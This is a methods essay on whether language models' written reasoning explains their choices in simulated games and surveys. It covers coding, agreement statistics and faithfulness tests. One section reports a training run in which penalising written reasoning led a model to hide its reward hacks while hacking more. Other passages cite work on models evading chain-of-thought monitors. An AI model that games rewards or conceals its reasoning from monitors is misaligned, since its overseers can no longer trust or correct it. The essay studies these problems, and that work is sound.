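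*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a transcript can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A shopper might examine the right-hand stockings longest because of where they lay, notice that they were soft, and choose them for that reason. The explanation "They felt soft" would then be true but incomplete. Similarly, a hint can steer a model towards facts that then lead it to its answer. If transcripts rarely mention the hint, that shows they leave out causes, but not that the reasons they do give had no effect.

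Models also leave things out of their reasoning transcripts when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for answers that a model reached through a plainly illogical step without saying so. It confirmed such shortcuts in 13 of 69 questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 5 of 114 for the same model with its thinking mode on, and 2 of 172 for DeepSeek-R1.

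In separate sessions, these models flagged an illogical step in every confirmed case, which the paper presents as evidence that the strongest models recognise their own errors. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking also flagged 40 of the other 56 answers. A researcher who used a model to audit its own transcripts this way would spend most of the time checking false alarms.

### A training run that changed the transcripts but not the behaviour

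How often a transcript mentions an influence also depends on what the developer rewarded and punished in training. For example, while developing Gemini 4 Argon, Google found that in one training run a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

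The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The shortcuts, called reward hacks, earn the training reward without doing the task properly. At the start of the run, the model did not mention 11.2 percent of its reward hacks. By the end, the share was 36.4 percent. Words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common.

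A researcher who coded these transcripts for intentions to cheat would have reported a steep decline while cheating was probably increasing. The run was small and not part of any released model. Google also did a similar run in which the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning text probably caused the decline.

Social scientists rarely know how training has affected what a commercial model writes. If training discouraged a model from writing about domination or prejudice, its transcripts might lack those themes even where its choices reflect them. This problem also affects comparisons between models. Payne found that Gemini wrote about unpredictability far more than GPT-5.2 did, and part of that gap could come from what each company trained its model to write about.

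Some models can also adjust their reasoning text on request. Cheng reports that Gemini models do better than OpenAI's on a test of this ability, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest score of any current model. An instruction such as "stay in character as a calm and rational leader" might therefore change the reasoning a researcher reads more than it changes the decision.

### Comparing runs with and without a requested reason

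A researcher can test whether asking a model for reasons changes its choices by dropping the request and comparing the choices. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this with a survey on affordable housing in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* Three open-weight models answered as American residents with a given party and housing situation. The survey asked whether they would support a housing project and vote for it, once for a project an eighth of a mile from home and once for one two miles away.

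For each model, Cai and colleagues selected 90 sets of prompts and ran each set in three formats, in which the model gave only its choices, chose and then briefly explained, or explained and then chose. The profile, questions and question order stayed the same. Each set had four answers, so each format with an explanation produced 360 answers to compare with the choice-only format.

| Model | Answers that changed when the reason came first | Answers that changed when the reason came afterwards | Difference |
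|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 20.6 percent | 3.6 percent | 17.0 points |
| Phi-4 14B | 29.7 percent | 20.6 percent | 9.1 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3 percent | 1.4 percent | 33.9 points |

In the reason-first format, all of Gemma's changes and most of Qwen's were towards less support for the housing. Phi's went both ways: 15.3 percent of its answers became less supportive and 14.4 percent became more supportive, so its average barely moved. A researcher who checked only the average would have concluded that asking Phi for reasons made no difference.

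The study doesn't report a second run of the choice-only format, so it's unclear how many answers would have changed by chance. The reason-afterwards format gives a rough estimate, because an explanation can't affect a choice that comes before it. On that basis, Qwen and Gemma are stable, and nearly all of Gemma's 35.3 percent comes from writing the reason first.

Phi's result is harder to interpret. Its 20.6 percent could come from random variation or from the changed instructions, since with "choose, then explain" the request for an explanation is already in the prompt when the model chooses. Random variation seems unlikely to account for all of it, because in the main part of the study Phi gave the same answer in every session in at least half of the groups of respondents. Running the choice-only format twice would show how much of it is random.

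This result makes it hard to use stated reasons to explain a model's ordinary choices. When the reason comes first, it could have influenced the choice, but all three models often choose differently than they would have without the request. When the reason comes afterwards, two of the models choose almost as usual, but the reason can't have produced the choice. Cai and colleagues therefore treat the request for a reason as part of the measuring instrument. Researchers who collect choices in one run and reasons in another shouldn't use those reasons to explain the choices.

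The experiment also can't show that the content of the reasons affected support. The reason-first explanations mentioned distance 14 to 34 percentage points more often than the others, depending on the model, and support fell in two of the models. The focus on distance may have lowered support, but any text at that point in the answer might have done the same.

Some reasoning models allow a similar comparison because their thinking mode can be turned off. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) ran four models with thinking on and off to test whether they detect impossible statistics in a source. All four failed in both modes, scoring sources with impossible statistics within 0.03 of sources with valid ones. The reasoning therefore neither caused the weakness nor corrected it, and a model's written assessment of a source would be a poor guide to why it trusted that source.

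If a model behaves the same with reasoning on and off, the reasoning may still have affected its choice when it was on, because a model may reach the same conclusion in different ways. Researchers also can't run this comparison on the newest models, whose reasoning can't be turned off.

### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the reasoning

A more direct test leaves the request in place and edits what the model wrote. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning off partway, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue, and checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same after the cut, the model didn't need the missing reasoning. The models relied on their written steps much more on some tasks than on others, and on most tasks larger models relied on them less.

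The variation between tasks suggests where to trust a transcript. Some problems are too long for a model to solve without writing out intermediate results, so its answer depends partly on the text. For example, GPT-4o-mini failed on Fan's mathematics problems when the format left out the reasoning.

In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind planted hints complicated enough that a model had to work through them to use them, and that work then appeared in the transcript. They distinguish reasoning used to compute an answer from reasoning used to rationalise one.

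Most choices in social simulations need little computation. A model can pick ATTACK or "somewhat oppose" in a single step, so the reasoning it writes beforehand may not affect the choice. A researcher who wants informative transcripts could give the agents a problem that requires work, such as calculating which of five prices would earn the most given last month's sales. Removing the calculation from the transcript and checking whether the agent picks a worse price would show whether it relied on the calculation.

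When a choice has no correct answer, so accuracy cannot be measured, a researcher can replace the stated reasons and see how the choice changes. Kim and Boggust propose editing individual reasons in a transcript and checking whether the simulated action changes as it should. Fish and colleagues had already done something similar with their pricing agents, and their work is the strongest example in economics.

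As in Lee's market, each agent's plans and insights went into its next prompt. Of the 88,419 sentences in the plans from 42 sessions, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. About 60 percent of the 221 came from agents whose instructions stressed long-run profit. Those agents also charged more than the others, who were told that a lower price usually sells more. So far this is only a correlation, since the instructions could have produced both the sentences and the prices.

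Fish and colleagues then reset each session to an earlier point, replaced the agent's plan with a single sentence from another plan, blanked its insights, and had it set the price again. They tested three sentences, one of which began "Avoid drastic price drops", on both agents in 12 periods of each of 42 sessions, for a total of 3,024 cases. Prices rose by an average of 0.039, about 5 percent of the markup a monopolist would add to the production cost of 1. Four sentences in favour of undercutting, tested in 4,032 cases, lowered prices by 0.038.

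The agents also lost their insights and the rest of their old plan, and Fish and colleagues acknowledge that the measured effect combines several changes. The two experiments together allow a correction. If losing the old notes moves prices by the same amount in both, it cancels out when one result is subtracted from the other:

> (price-war sentence + lost notes) − (undercutting sentence + lost notes)
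> = 0.039 − (−0.038) = 0.077

The wording of the plan therefore affected prices, but it is unknown how much of the 0.077 is due to each kind of sentence. A control with a neutral sentence, such as a remark about the number of periods played, would show this.

The experiment also shows that counting how often a motive is mentioned is a poor way to measure its importance. Only about one sentence in 370 mentioned a price war. The implanted warnings raised prices by 0.058 for agents told about the benefits of undercutting but by only 0.020 for agents told to focus on profit. Fish and colleagues infer that the profit-focused agents were already avoiding price wars, usually without writing about them.

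This result doesn't extend to every kind of rationale. The agents read in their instructions that the files came from "a previous copy of yourself" and would help inform their pricing strategy. An implanted plan is therefore close to an order, and a model trained to follow instructions will tend to follow it. A private rationale that the software saves for the researcher and never returns to the agent can't influence later choices in this way.

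The experiment also doesn't show how much the agents' original plans mattered. An implanted sentence can change a price even if the agent's own plans only recorded what it was going to do anyway. To measure the effect of the original plans, a researcher would delete the price-war sentences from plans where the agents wrote them on their own, leave everything else unchanged, and rerun those periods.

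### Payne's argument that the reasons inform the decisions

In an appendix, Payne asks whether the models' rationales inform their decisions or merely justify them afterwards. Payne's answer relies mainly on the order of the three phases. The model reflects and forecasts before it decides, so it "cannot 'peek ahead'" to its decision, and the reflection can't be a justification of it.

The order of the phases in Payne's simulation shows only that the reflection could have influenced the action. The same model reads the same crisis and produces both, so a trained tendency towards caution could lead it to write cautiously in the first phase and act cautiously in the third, even if it ignored the reflection when choosing.

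Payne also cites patterns in the results. Claude made the most accurate forecasts and won the most games, which suggests that it used its forecasts. GPT-5.2 came second on both measures and Gemini third. But with only three models, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. The order of wins also changed in games with deadlines, most of which Claude lost.

Claude wrote that it would not go past step 850, the threat to strike cities, and it never went further. A tendency to stop at that step would explain both the statement and the behaviour. Each side also sees the record of past turns, so a late statement like this might describe what Claude had already been doing. The last pattern, a systematic relation between signals and actions, concerns two kinds of choice, not the reasons for either.

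Payne's appendix also reports evidence against a connection between the stated reasons and the choices. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 wrote that its position was deteriorating and still held back. With a deadline, it wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat" and escalated. Payne concludes that deadlines strengthen the link between GPT-5.2's reasoning and its behaviour. Another explanation is that adding a deadline to the prompt changed both what the model wrote and what it chose.

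Rerunning a turn with an edited reflection would separate these explanations. The researcher saves the state of a game just before a decision and changes one judgement in the reflection. It should be a judgement that the record of past turns leaves open, or the model will see a contradiction. An invented example:

> Original: Beta has kept its word so far. Its threat to respond is probably real.
> Edited: Beta has kept its word so far. Its threat to respond is probably a bluff.

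The researcher then runs the decision many times with each of four versions.

| Reflection in the prompt | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| Original | How much the decision varies by chance |
| Original judgement in different words | Whether rewriting alone changes the decision |
| Opposite judgement | Whether the content changes the decision |
| No reflection | Whether the decision needs a written reflection at all |

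The model based its forecast on the original reflection, so if the researcher leaves the forecast unchanged, the prompt may contain a forecast that Beta will retaliate beside a judgement that it is bluffing. Generating a new forecast in every run avoids this and captures the reflection's whole effect, including its effect through the forecast. With 50 runs of each version, this takes about 400 calls for one turn.

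Suppose the agent uses a nuclear weapon in 30 percent of runs with either the original or the reworded reflection, but in 60 percent when the reflection calls the threat a bluff. The reflection would then be shaping the decision, and Payne's claim would have direct support for that turn. If the rate stayed near 30 percent in all four versions, the reflection would accompany the decision without shaping it, even if it seemed to explain the decision well.

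The results could also be mixed. The opposite judgement might raise the rate to 60 percent, while deleting the reflection might leave it at 30. That would mean a written judgement can steer the model, but the model normally reaches the same decision without one. A reader of the original transcript would then be right about what the agent took the threat to be, but wrong to think that writing it down affected the decision.

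## Coding and counting what the transcripts say

Editing one reflection and rerunning the turn can show whether that reflection mattered. Most studies of transcripts make broader claims, such as that one model reasons about the future more than another. To support such a claim, a researcher has to sort thousands of passages into categories and count them.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models faced each other and classic strategies such as tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Each match had a fixed 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of ending after each round, depending on the tournament, and the models knew the figure. They wrote 31,949 short rationales, each followed by a move.

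Payne and Alloui-Cros drew a random tenth of the rationales and had two language models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, code each one. The coders recorded whether a rationale mentioned how long the match might last (explicitly, implicitly or not at all) and whether it modelled the opponent. They found references to the time horizon in 94 percent of rationales from Google's Gemini players and 76 percent of those from OpenAI's, and modelling of the opponent in about three quarters of each. In the tournament where matches had a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, Gemini cooperated on 2 percent of its moves and OpenAI's model on 96 percent. Payne and Alloui-Cros concluded that Gemini reasons more like a game theorist, and that the reasoning in the rationales is "instrumental" to the decisions.

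### Writing the codebook

A codebook gives the rules for sorting passages into categories. The rules have to settle borderline cases, or two careful readers can count different things in the same category.

That happened with opponent modelling. Gemini answered yes only if the rationale named a strategy or a type of player, as in "they seem to be a TitForTat player". Claude also answered yes if the agent merely reacted to earlier moves, as in "since they have cooperated, I will". Payne and Alloui-Cros noticed this and discuss it, but they kept the rule as it was. A clearer codebook would split the category, as in this table of invented passages:

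| Code | Passage that counts | Similar passage that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts to past moves | "They defected, so I will too" | "Defecting is safer whatever they do" |
| Predicts the next move | "They will probably defect again" | "They defected last round" |
| Names a strategy | "They seem to be playing tit for tat" | "They have been friendly so far" |

Researchers usually find such distinctions by trying a draft codebook on a few dozen passages and discussing every disagreement. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this kind of practice on borderline cases makes a codebook usable, for models as well as people. Prompts always did better with refined instructions than without them. But the study measured agreement on the same five transcripts it had used to choose its prompts, so it describes its figures as developmental. A researcher should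 test the finished codebook on passages that were not used to write it.

### People, keywords and models as coders

Payne's 780,000 words would take one person about 50 hours just to read, so researchers look for faster coders than people.

Keyword rules are the simplest substitute. Chupilkin searched each reasoning entry for recurring phrases and assigned it one dominant logic: precaution or preemption, cooperation under an unknown horizon, backward induction, or trust and signalling. Entries that fitted none went into a residual category. Anyone can rerun such rules and get the same counts. But a phrase search can't tell a consideration the agent weighed and rejected from one it acted on. Chupilkin also took the phrases from the logs being coded, so the rules probably fit those logs better than they would fit new ones.

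A second language model can code transcripts by applying a written definition instead of a phrase list. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) cites a finding that the clarity and concreteness of a category predicted GPT-4's coding performance better than the size of the codebook did. "Names a strategy" should therefore be easier to code than "models the opponent".

A coding model may also share tendencies with the model whose text it codes. Claude 3 Haiku played in the last of the seven tournaments, so some of the rationales it coded were its own.

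### Hiding the action from the coder

A coder who knows that an agent attacked will tend to find aggressive reasons in a vague sentence. The assigned code then depends partly on the action, so a later finding that aggressive reasons go with attacks is partly circular. Coders should therefore see the text without the action, the model's name or the experimental condition.

Deleting the action field isn't enough, because rationales often state the move. In an invented example:

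> Before: They defected twice, so I expect another defection. I will defect as well.
> After: They defected twice, so I expect another defection. (Move removed.)

Coders should also work without seeing each other's codes. In *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), a study of urban planning, two Claude models coded the text and a third model settled their disagreements. Two of the researchers then confirmed or corrected the resulting codes. People tend to leave an existing code alone, so agreement measured this way is probably higher than independent coding would give.

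### Measuring agreement

If two coders both say yes to nearly everything, they will agree most of the time even if neither reads the text. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

> κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Payne and Alloui-Cros report how often each coder said yes to opponent modelling and how often the two agreed, which is enough to reconstruct the full table. Per 100 rationales, with rounded cells:

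| | Claude: yes | Claude: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini: yes | 72.5 | 0.5 | 73.0 |
| Gemini: no | 13.0 | 14.0 | 27.0 |
| Total | 85.5 | 14.5 | 100 |

The coders agreed on 86.6 percent of rationales. Coders who said yes at these rates but paid no attention to the text would agree 66.3 percent of the time:

> chance agreement = 0.730 × 0.855 + 0.270 × 0.145 = 0.663
> κ = (0.866 − 0.663) / (1 − 0.663) = 0.60

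This matches the figure in the study's appendix, which also gives 0.75 for the time horizon. The methods section gives a single kappa of 0.79, which matches neither.

The verbal labels for kappa are only conventions. *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2025) calls values from 0.60 to 0.80 substantial, while Payne and Alloui-Cros call their 0.60 moderate. The table is more informative than either label, because it shows that Claude coded yes and Gemini coded no in about 97 percent of the disagreements. With thresholds that far apart, their kappa couldn't have exceeded 0.63, so more careful coding would hardly have helped, but a clearer rule would have.

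Most of the study's later comparisons use only the rationales on which both coders agreed. This excludes most of the rationales in which the agent reacts to the opponent without naming a strategy.

When a category is rare, kappa can be low even if coders mostly agree, and a single answer can change it a lot. Suppose two coders each find a threat in 5 of 100 passages, with 2 passages in common. They agree on 94 passages, but kappa is only 0.37. If one coder changes one answer so that they have 3 in common, kappa rises to 0.52. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports the same pattern of high agreement and low reliability scores when people recoded texts from published studies. In four of those studies, where fewer than 14 percent of the labels were positive, raw agreement was above 85 percent, but Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, was below 0.45. Researchers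 should therefore report raw agreement, kappa and the table of the coders' answers.

Agreement between coders also depends on which passages are recoded. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) looked for strong identity claims in an online community of AI agents and had a second model recode 100 records. The first model had flagged half of these, but only 5.7 percent of the whole collection. The study warns that the resulting kappa of 0.37 applies to the sample, not the collection.

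Standard kappa also assumes one code per passage. If one coder marks a passage "retaliation" and "reputation" and the other marks it "retaliation" and "deadline", this counts as complete disagreement. *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use* (2026) recommends Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared codes by the number of distinct codes the two coders used, giving one third in this example.

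High agreement doesn't show that the codes are right, since two models can misread a transcript in the same way. *Agreement Is Not Quality* therefore had experts check human and model coding blind, without treating the human consensus as the truth.

### When the coder changes the conclusion

A few wrong codes do little harm if they don't change the study's result. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often the result stays the same when models do the coding. They had 18 language models do 37 coding tasks from 21 social science datasets, using several versions of each prompt. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the human codes and again with each set of model codes. A typical hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

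Conclusions based on the best models' codes were wrong for about 31 percent of hypotheses, and those based on the smallest models' codes were wrong for about half. A conclusion counted as wrong if it found an effect that the human codes didn't show, missed one that they did, or got the direction of an effect wrong. Conclusions picked at random would be wrong 62.5 percent of the time. The error rate approached 70 percent for results near the threshold of statistical significance, where a small change in the codes can change the conclusion.

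The risk ranged from 5 percent for detecting humour to over 65 percent for some attempts to classify ideology and framing. Categories such as "preemptive logic" are closer to framing than to humour.

Researchers who want a particular answer can nearly always find a combination of model and prompt that produces it. At least one combination gave a false positive for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses with no real effect, and at least one reversed the direction of 68.3 percent of the real effects. On average, though, the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1 percent of the explained variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion. Careful prompt writing therefore offers little protection, and trying many combinations but reporting only one is dangerous.

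Baumann and colleagues tested GPT-4o and open-weight models that newer systems have overtaken, and limited each answer to 20 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. Current models may do better, but the study removed passages on which the human coders disagreed, and real transcripts contain many of those.

With only 100 human-coded texts and no model codes, the false positive rate was about 10 percent, compared with 30 to 40 percent when researchers mixed human and model codes without a correction. Small samples miss real effects, however, and even with 1,000 human codes the overall risk of error was about 20 percent. For a study of transcripts, it makes sense to choose the coding model and prompt in advance, code a random sample by hand, and rerun the main comparison with a second coding model.

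### Shuffling the rationales

Suppose coders read rationales with the move removed, guess each move, and are right 92 percent of the time. If the agents cooperated on 85 percent of moves and the coders guessed "cooperate" equally often, they would be right about 75 percent of the time by chance. Researchers can control for this by shuffling the rationales, so that each is paired with the move from another case, and scoring the guesses again. Only the difference in accuracy between the real and shuffled pairs is evidence that the rationales are related to the moves.

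The shuffling has to stay within one experimental condition, as Gemini's results in the prisoner's dilemma study show. Across all the tournaments in the study's table, Gemini cooperated 75 percent of the time when its rationale mentioned the time horizon and 81 percent when it didn't, as if thinking about the end made it defect. This pattern came from one tournament, where matches had a 75 percent chance of ending after each round and Gemini almost always mentioned the horizon and almost always defected. Without that tournament, the order reverses, to 86 percent against 81.

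Researchers can also test the coder by shuffling rationales. If a coder sees the game's history alongside the rationale, the researcher can swap in a rationale from another game. If the code stays the same, the coder is probably coding the history rather than the rationale.

Passing this control doesn't show that the reasons caused the moves. A model that chose first and justified afterwards would also discuss its opponent more when it defected, because the easiest way to justify defecting is to mention that the opponent defected. This counters Payne and Alloui-Cros's argument that a model inventing justifications would have no reason to vary them as systematically as these models did.

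The best evidence that the rationales affect the moves comes from a mistake. In the tournament where each match had a 75 percent chance of ending after every round, one Gemini rationale put the expected length at 4 rounds instead of 1.33, and Gemini then cooperated. This was the only coded case in that tournament where Gemini mentioned the horizon and still cooperated. Correcting the number in the rationale and rerunning the move would show whether the error affected the decision.

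### What the percentage is a percentage of

Chupilkin reports that cooperation under an unknown horizon was the most common logic in the baseline game, accounting for 50.8 percent of reasoning entries. But longer games produce more entries. If each agent writes one per period, the baseline breaks down like this:

| How the game went | Games | Entries per game | Total entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| War in period 1 | 51 | 2 | 102 |
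| War in period 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Peace for all ten periods | 28 | 20 | 560 |
| Total | 80 | | 666 |

The peaceful games were 35 percent of the total but produced 84 percent of the entries. Sonnet never went to war in the baseline, so its 20 games account for 400 entries, or 60 percent. The 50.8 percent therefore mostly reflects what Sonnet wrote repeatedly, with its own earlier reasons in the prompt.

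Suppose that 60 percent of entries in peaceful games are cooperative and none in the war games are. Pooling all entries would then give a cooperative share of 50.5 percent, almost the reported figure, while averaging the shares from each game would give 21 percent.

The same problem affects comparisons between versions. When Chupilkin added a third player, cooperative reasoning fell to 41.1 percent of entries. But fewer games were peaceful, and by the same arithmetic those games supplied only about 61 percent of the entries. On the assumption above, that would cut the cooperative share to about 37 percent even if agents in peaceful games reasoned as before.

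In games with a known end, backward induction made up only 27.3 percent of entries, although every game ended in war. Sixty of the 80 games ended immediately and produced about 28 percent of the entries, so backward induction could have led to every one of those wars and still made up a minority of the entries.

The counts also show a weakness in the keyword rules. Precaution or preemption accounted for 27.9 percent of baseline entries, or about 186. The games that ended in war produced 106 entries, so at least 80 of the 186 came from games in which nobody attacked. Those agents may have feared an attack and cooperated anyway, or the keywords may have matched cooperative reasoning that mentioned the worst outcome.

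One remedy is to calculate the share within each game and then average over games, separately for each model. Another is to compare only the entries from period 1, which the agents wrote before they had any history to repeat. The two-player versions have 160 of these entries, 40 from each model.

Counting the games in which a theme appears at least once has the opposite flaw, because a theme has more chances to appear in a longer game. If a model mentions commitment in 5 percent of its turns, the theme will appear in about 30 percent of 7-turn games and 87 percent of 40-turn games. This affects Payne's figures for commitment reasoning, which are percentages of games that lasted anywhere from a few turns to 40.

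Checking denominators can also expose mistakes. Payne writes that 12 games, or 35 percent, featured a comeback, but 12 is 35 percent of about 34 games, and the tournament had 21. A table in the same appendix gives 8 of 21. According to the text of the prisoner's dilemma study, 94 percent of Gemini's rationales mention the horizon, but the counts by tournament add up to 1,175 of 1,678, or 70 percent. For OpenAI's model, the two figures are 76 and 58 percent. The study doesn't explain the difference.

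### Few games behind many words

Payne's 780,000 words come from 21 games. GPT-5.2's reversal under deadlines, from no wins in four games to six in eight, rests on 12 of them. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance alone would split six wins and six losses at least this unevenly:

> chance that all 4 open-ended games are losses = 15 / 495 = 0.030
> chance that all 4 are wins = 15 / 495 = 0.030
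> two-sided p = 0.061

The one-sided figure of 3 percent counts only the pattern Payne saw. Nobody had reason to rule out the opposite pattern before the tournament, so the two-sided figure is fairer, and it is slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. Claude's opposite reversal gives the same p-value but isn't separate evidence, because half of Claude's 12 games are the same six games against GPT-5.2.

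Counting turns instead of games would make the result look far stronger, but only by treating the turns as independent. Turns in one game share an opponent and a scenario, and each depends on what happened before. A standard formula shows the cost:

> effective number = number of turns / (1 + (turns per game − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two turns in the same game, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). GPT-5.2 made about 280 forecasts, roughly 20 per game. If ρ were 0.5, these forecasts would provide as much information as about 27 independent ones.

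The researcher can fix this by treating the game as the unit of analysis, which means calculating one figure per game, such as the share of turns that mention credibility, and comparing games. To estimate uncertainty, the researcher resamples whole games instead of turns. Running a few more games helps much more than running longer ones. If GPT-5.2 had played four more open-ended games and lost them all, the p-value would have been 0.007.

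A large pooled count can also come mostly from one model. Payne's finding that most conditional threats failed rests largely on GPT-5.2, which made 241 of the 285. Other findings rest on very few transcripts. Payne and Alloui-Cros write that OpenAI's model considered the time horizon less as matches got shorter, mentioning it only 30 percent of the time in the 75 percent tournament, but that figure comes from 3 rationales out of 10.

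### Choosing which passages to quote

Any large collection of transcripts contains a striking sentence to support almost any theory. Payne quotes well under 1 percent of the tournament's text, and several passages appear more than once. The paper presents one of the repeated passages, about keeping opponents guessing, as an example of Gemini's preference for unpredictability, but the footnote cites a game in which Claude played itself. Readers who skip the footnote will take the passage as evidence of Gemini's personality.

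Researchers can make this kind of selection harder by drawing quotations at random from the passages with a given code and reporting how many such passages there were. It also helps to quote a passage that fits the claim badly. Payne and Alloui-Cros usefully print an identification number with most of the rationales they quote, so a reader with the data can look up the full text and read the quotation in context.

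## Deciding whether a result is a finding about AI systems

A simulation can represent people poorly and still be good evidence about the models in it. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had copies of the same open-weight model play each other in 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. When the models had to name a move without reasoning first, three large models cooperated every time. The effect disappeared when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". Behaviour that depends on two words would spoil a simulation of people, but a company that plans to let the model bargain with suppliers needs to know about it.

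A researcher who ran only the first version would have reported that all three models were cooperative, but the result depended on both the models and the two words. One of the three, Llama-3-70B, defected almost every time when it reasoned step by step before moving. Before attributing a tendency to a model, a researcher has to show that it persists under changes that shouldn't matter, and report which changes make it disappear.

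### Checking that a pattern holds

Repeated runs and reworded prompts are the first checks, but other parts of the simulation can also produce a pattern. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) describes a simulated social network whose agents have assigned personality traits. To audit their results, the researchers reran two of the main conditions with seven changes to the design, including different network shapes, double the memory and a higher temperature, and then with a different model. They chose the changes before looking at any results, so they could not drop one that broke the pattern. They checked only whether each effect kept its direction, which is a realistic standard because the size of an effect nearly always changes.

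To separate the effect of the model from the effect of its role, a study needs to have every model play every role. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) did this with eight models and six roles in a simulated crisis over Greenland. It used each model's choices to estimate the weights the model gave to different outcomes, once for each of the 48 model-role combinations and once per model across all roles. In every case it checked, the separate and combined estimates agreed in sign and order. If the weights had changed with the role, the results would have been findings about the role descriptions rather than the models.

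The study also plans to use those weights to predict how often each model will escalate in a separate benchmark of foreign policy decisions, and then compare the predictions with the benchmark's published rates. This is the most demanding check because the predictions can turn out to be wrong. If a claimed tendency predicts nothing outside the simulation, it describes only that simulation.

### Whether models have strategic personalities

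Payne attributes a personality to each model in the nuclear tournament, calling Claude Sonnet 4 "a calculating hawk", GPT-5.2 "Jekyll and Hyde" and Gemini 3 Flash "the madman". Payne also sees striking parallels with the earlier prisoner's dilemma study, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, which found lasting "strategic fingerprints" in older models from the same companies. If a company's models kept the same character across different games and model generations, that would be an important finding.

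The nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues allows a third comparison because it tested GPT-5.2 again, along with a newer Claude and a newer, larger Gemini.

| Company | Prisoner's dilemma, 2025 | Nuclear crises, 2026 | Nuclear benchmark, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini: highly cooperative | GPT-5.2: passive without a deadline, aggressive with one | GPT-5.2: more nuclear answers under added pressure |
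| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2.5 Flash: ruthless | Gemini 3 Flash: erratic, often exceeded its signals | Gemini 3.1 Pro: most likely to choose no escalation (58 percent) and also nuclear use (1.9 percent) |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku: the most forgiving | Claude Sonnet 4: a calculating hawk | Claude Sonnet 4.5: among the least forceful, never chose nuclear use |

Google's models come closest to keeping the same character across the first two studies, while Anthropic's clearly don't. When Payne summarises the earlier work, he calls the Claude model in it "a flexible and sophisticated strategist", which could describe a hawk, unlike the phrase in the original abstract, "the most forgiving reciprocator".

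The evidence for the older fingerprints is also limited. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each combination of model tier and match length once, and Claude played in only one of the seven tournaments. They set the temperature of the newer OpenAI model to 0.7 but left Gemini at Google's default, so the temperature settings could explain part of the contrast between the two.

The deadline games are the strongest evidence in Payne's tournament against the idea that each model has a fixed personality. GPT-5.2's and Claude's results reversed in these games, and GPT-5.2's median peak on the escalation ladder rose to 900, while Claude's stayed around 850 with or without a deadline. Someone who had seen only the deadline games would have found the two models hard to tell apart by their median peaks.

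A conditional description fits better than "Jekyll and Hyde". GPT-5.2 holds back until it is about to lose, whereas Claude escalates to threatening strikes on cities whether or not it is about to lose. Unlike "Jekyll and Hyde", this description predicts that pressure should affect GPT-5.2 more than it affects Claude or Gemini.

The benchmark, which has a quite different design, gives this some support. The alarming sentences that Jensen and colleagues added to their prompts significantly raised GPT-5.2's share of nuclear answers, but not Claude's or Gemini's. This support is weak because the rise was small, it was not significant when the added text mentioned a tactical strike instead, and the benchmark did not test a deadline.

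### What wider comparisons add

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games, whereas every model in the benchmark chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers on escalation. Part of the gap arises because Payne counts games and the benchmark counts answers. A long game gives a model more chances to strike, just as it gives a theme more chances to appear in a transcript. A model with a 5 percent chance of striking on each turn would strike at least once in 64 percent of 20-turn games. GPT-5.2 happened to reach the level of tactical use in the same share of games, but its choices were less even, since it reached that level in every deadline game and in only 17 percent of the others.

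Claude Sonnet 4 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 86 percent of Payne's games, while its successor never chose nuclear use in the benchmark. The change of format explains at least some of this difference, because GPT-5.2, the same version in both studies, also looks far less aggressive in the benchmark. Measuring how much the new Claude version changed would require running both versions in the same simulation.

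Besides crises, the benchmark has 25 scenarios each on arms control, on stopping other countries' nuclear programmes, and on whether to build a bomb. To test whether two models really differed, Jensen and colleagues shuffled the answers between them within each scenario and checked how often chance produced as large a gap. Of the 28 pairs of models, 27 differed on escalation, 10 on arms control, and 5 on stopping other countries' programmes. No pair differed on building a bomb, because the models almost always answered against it.

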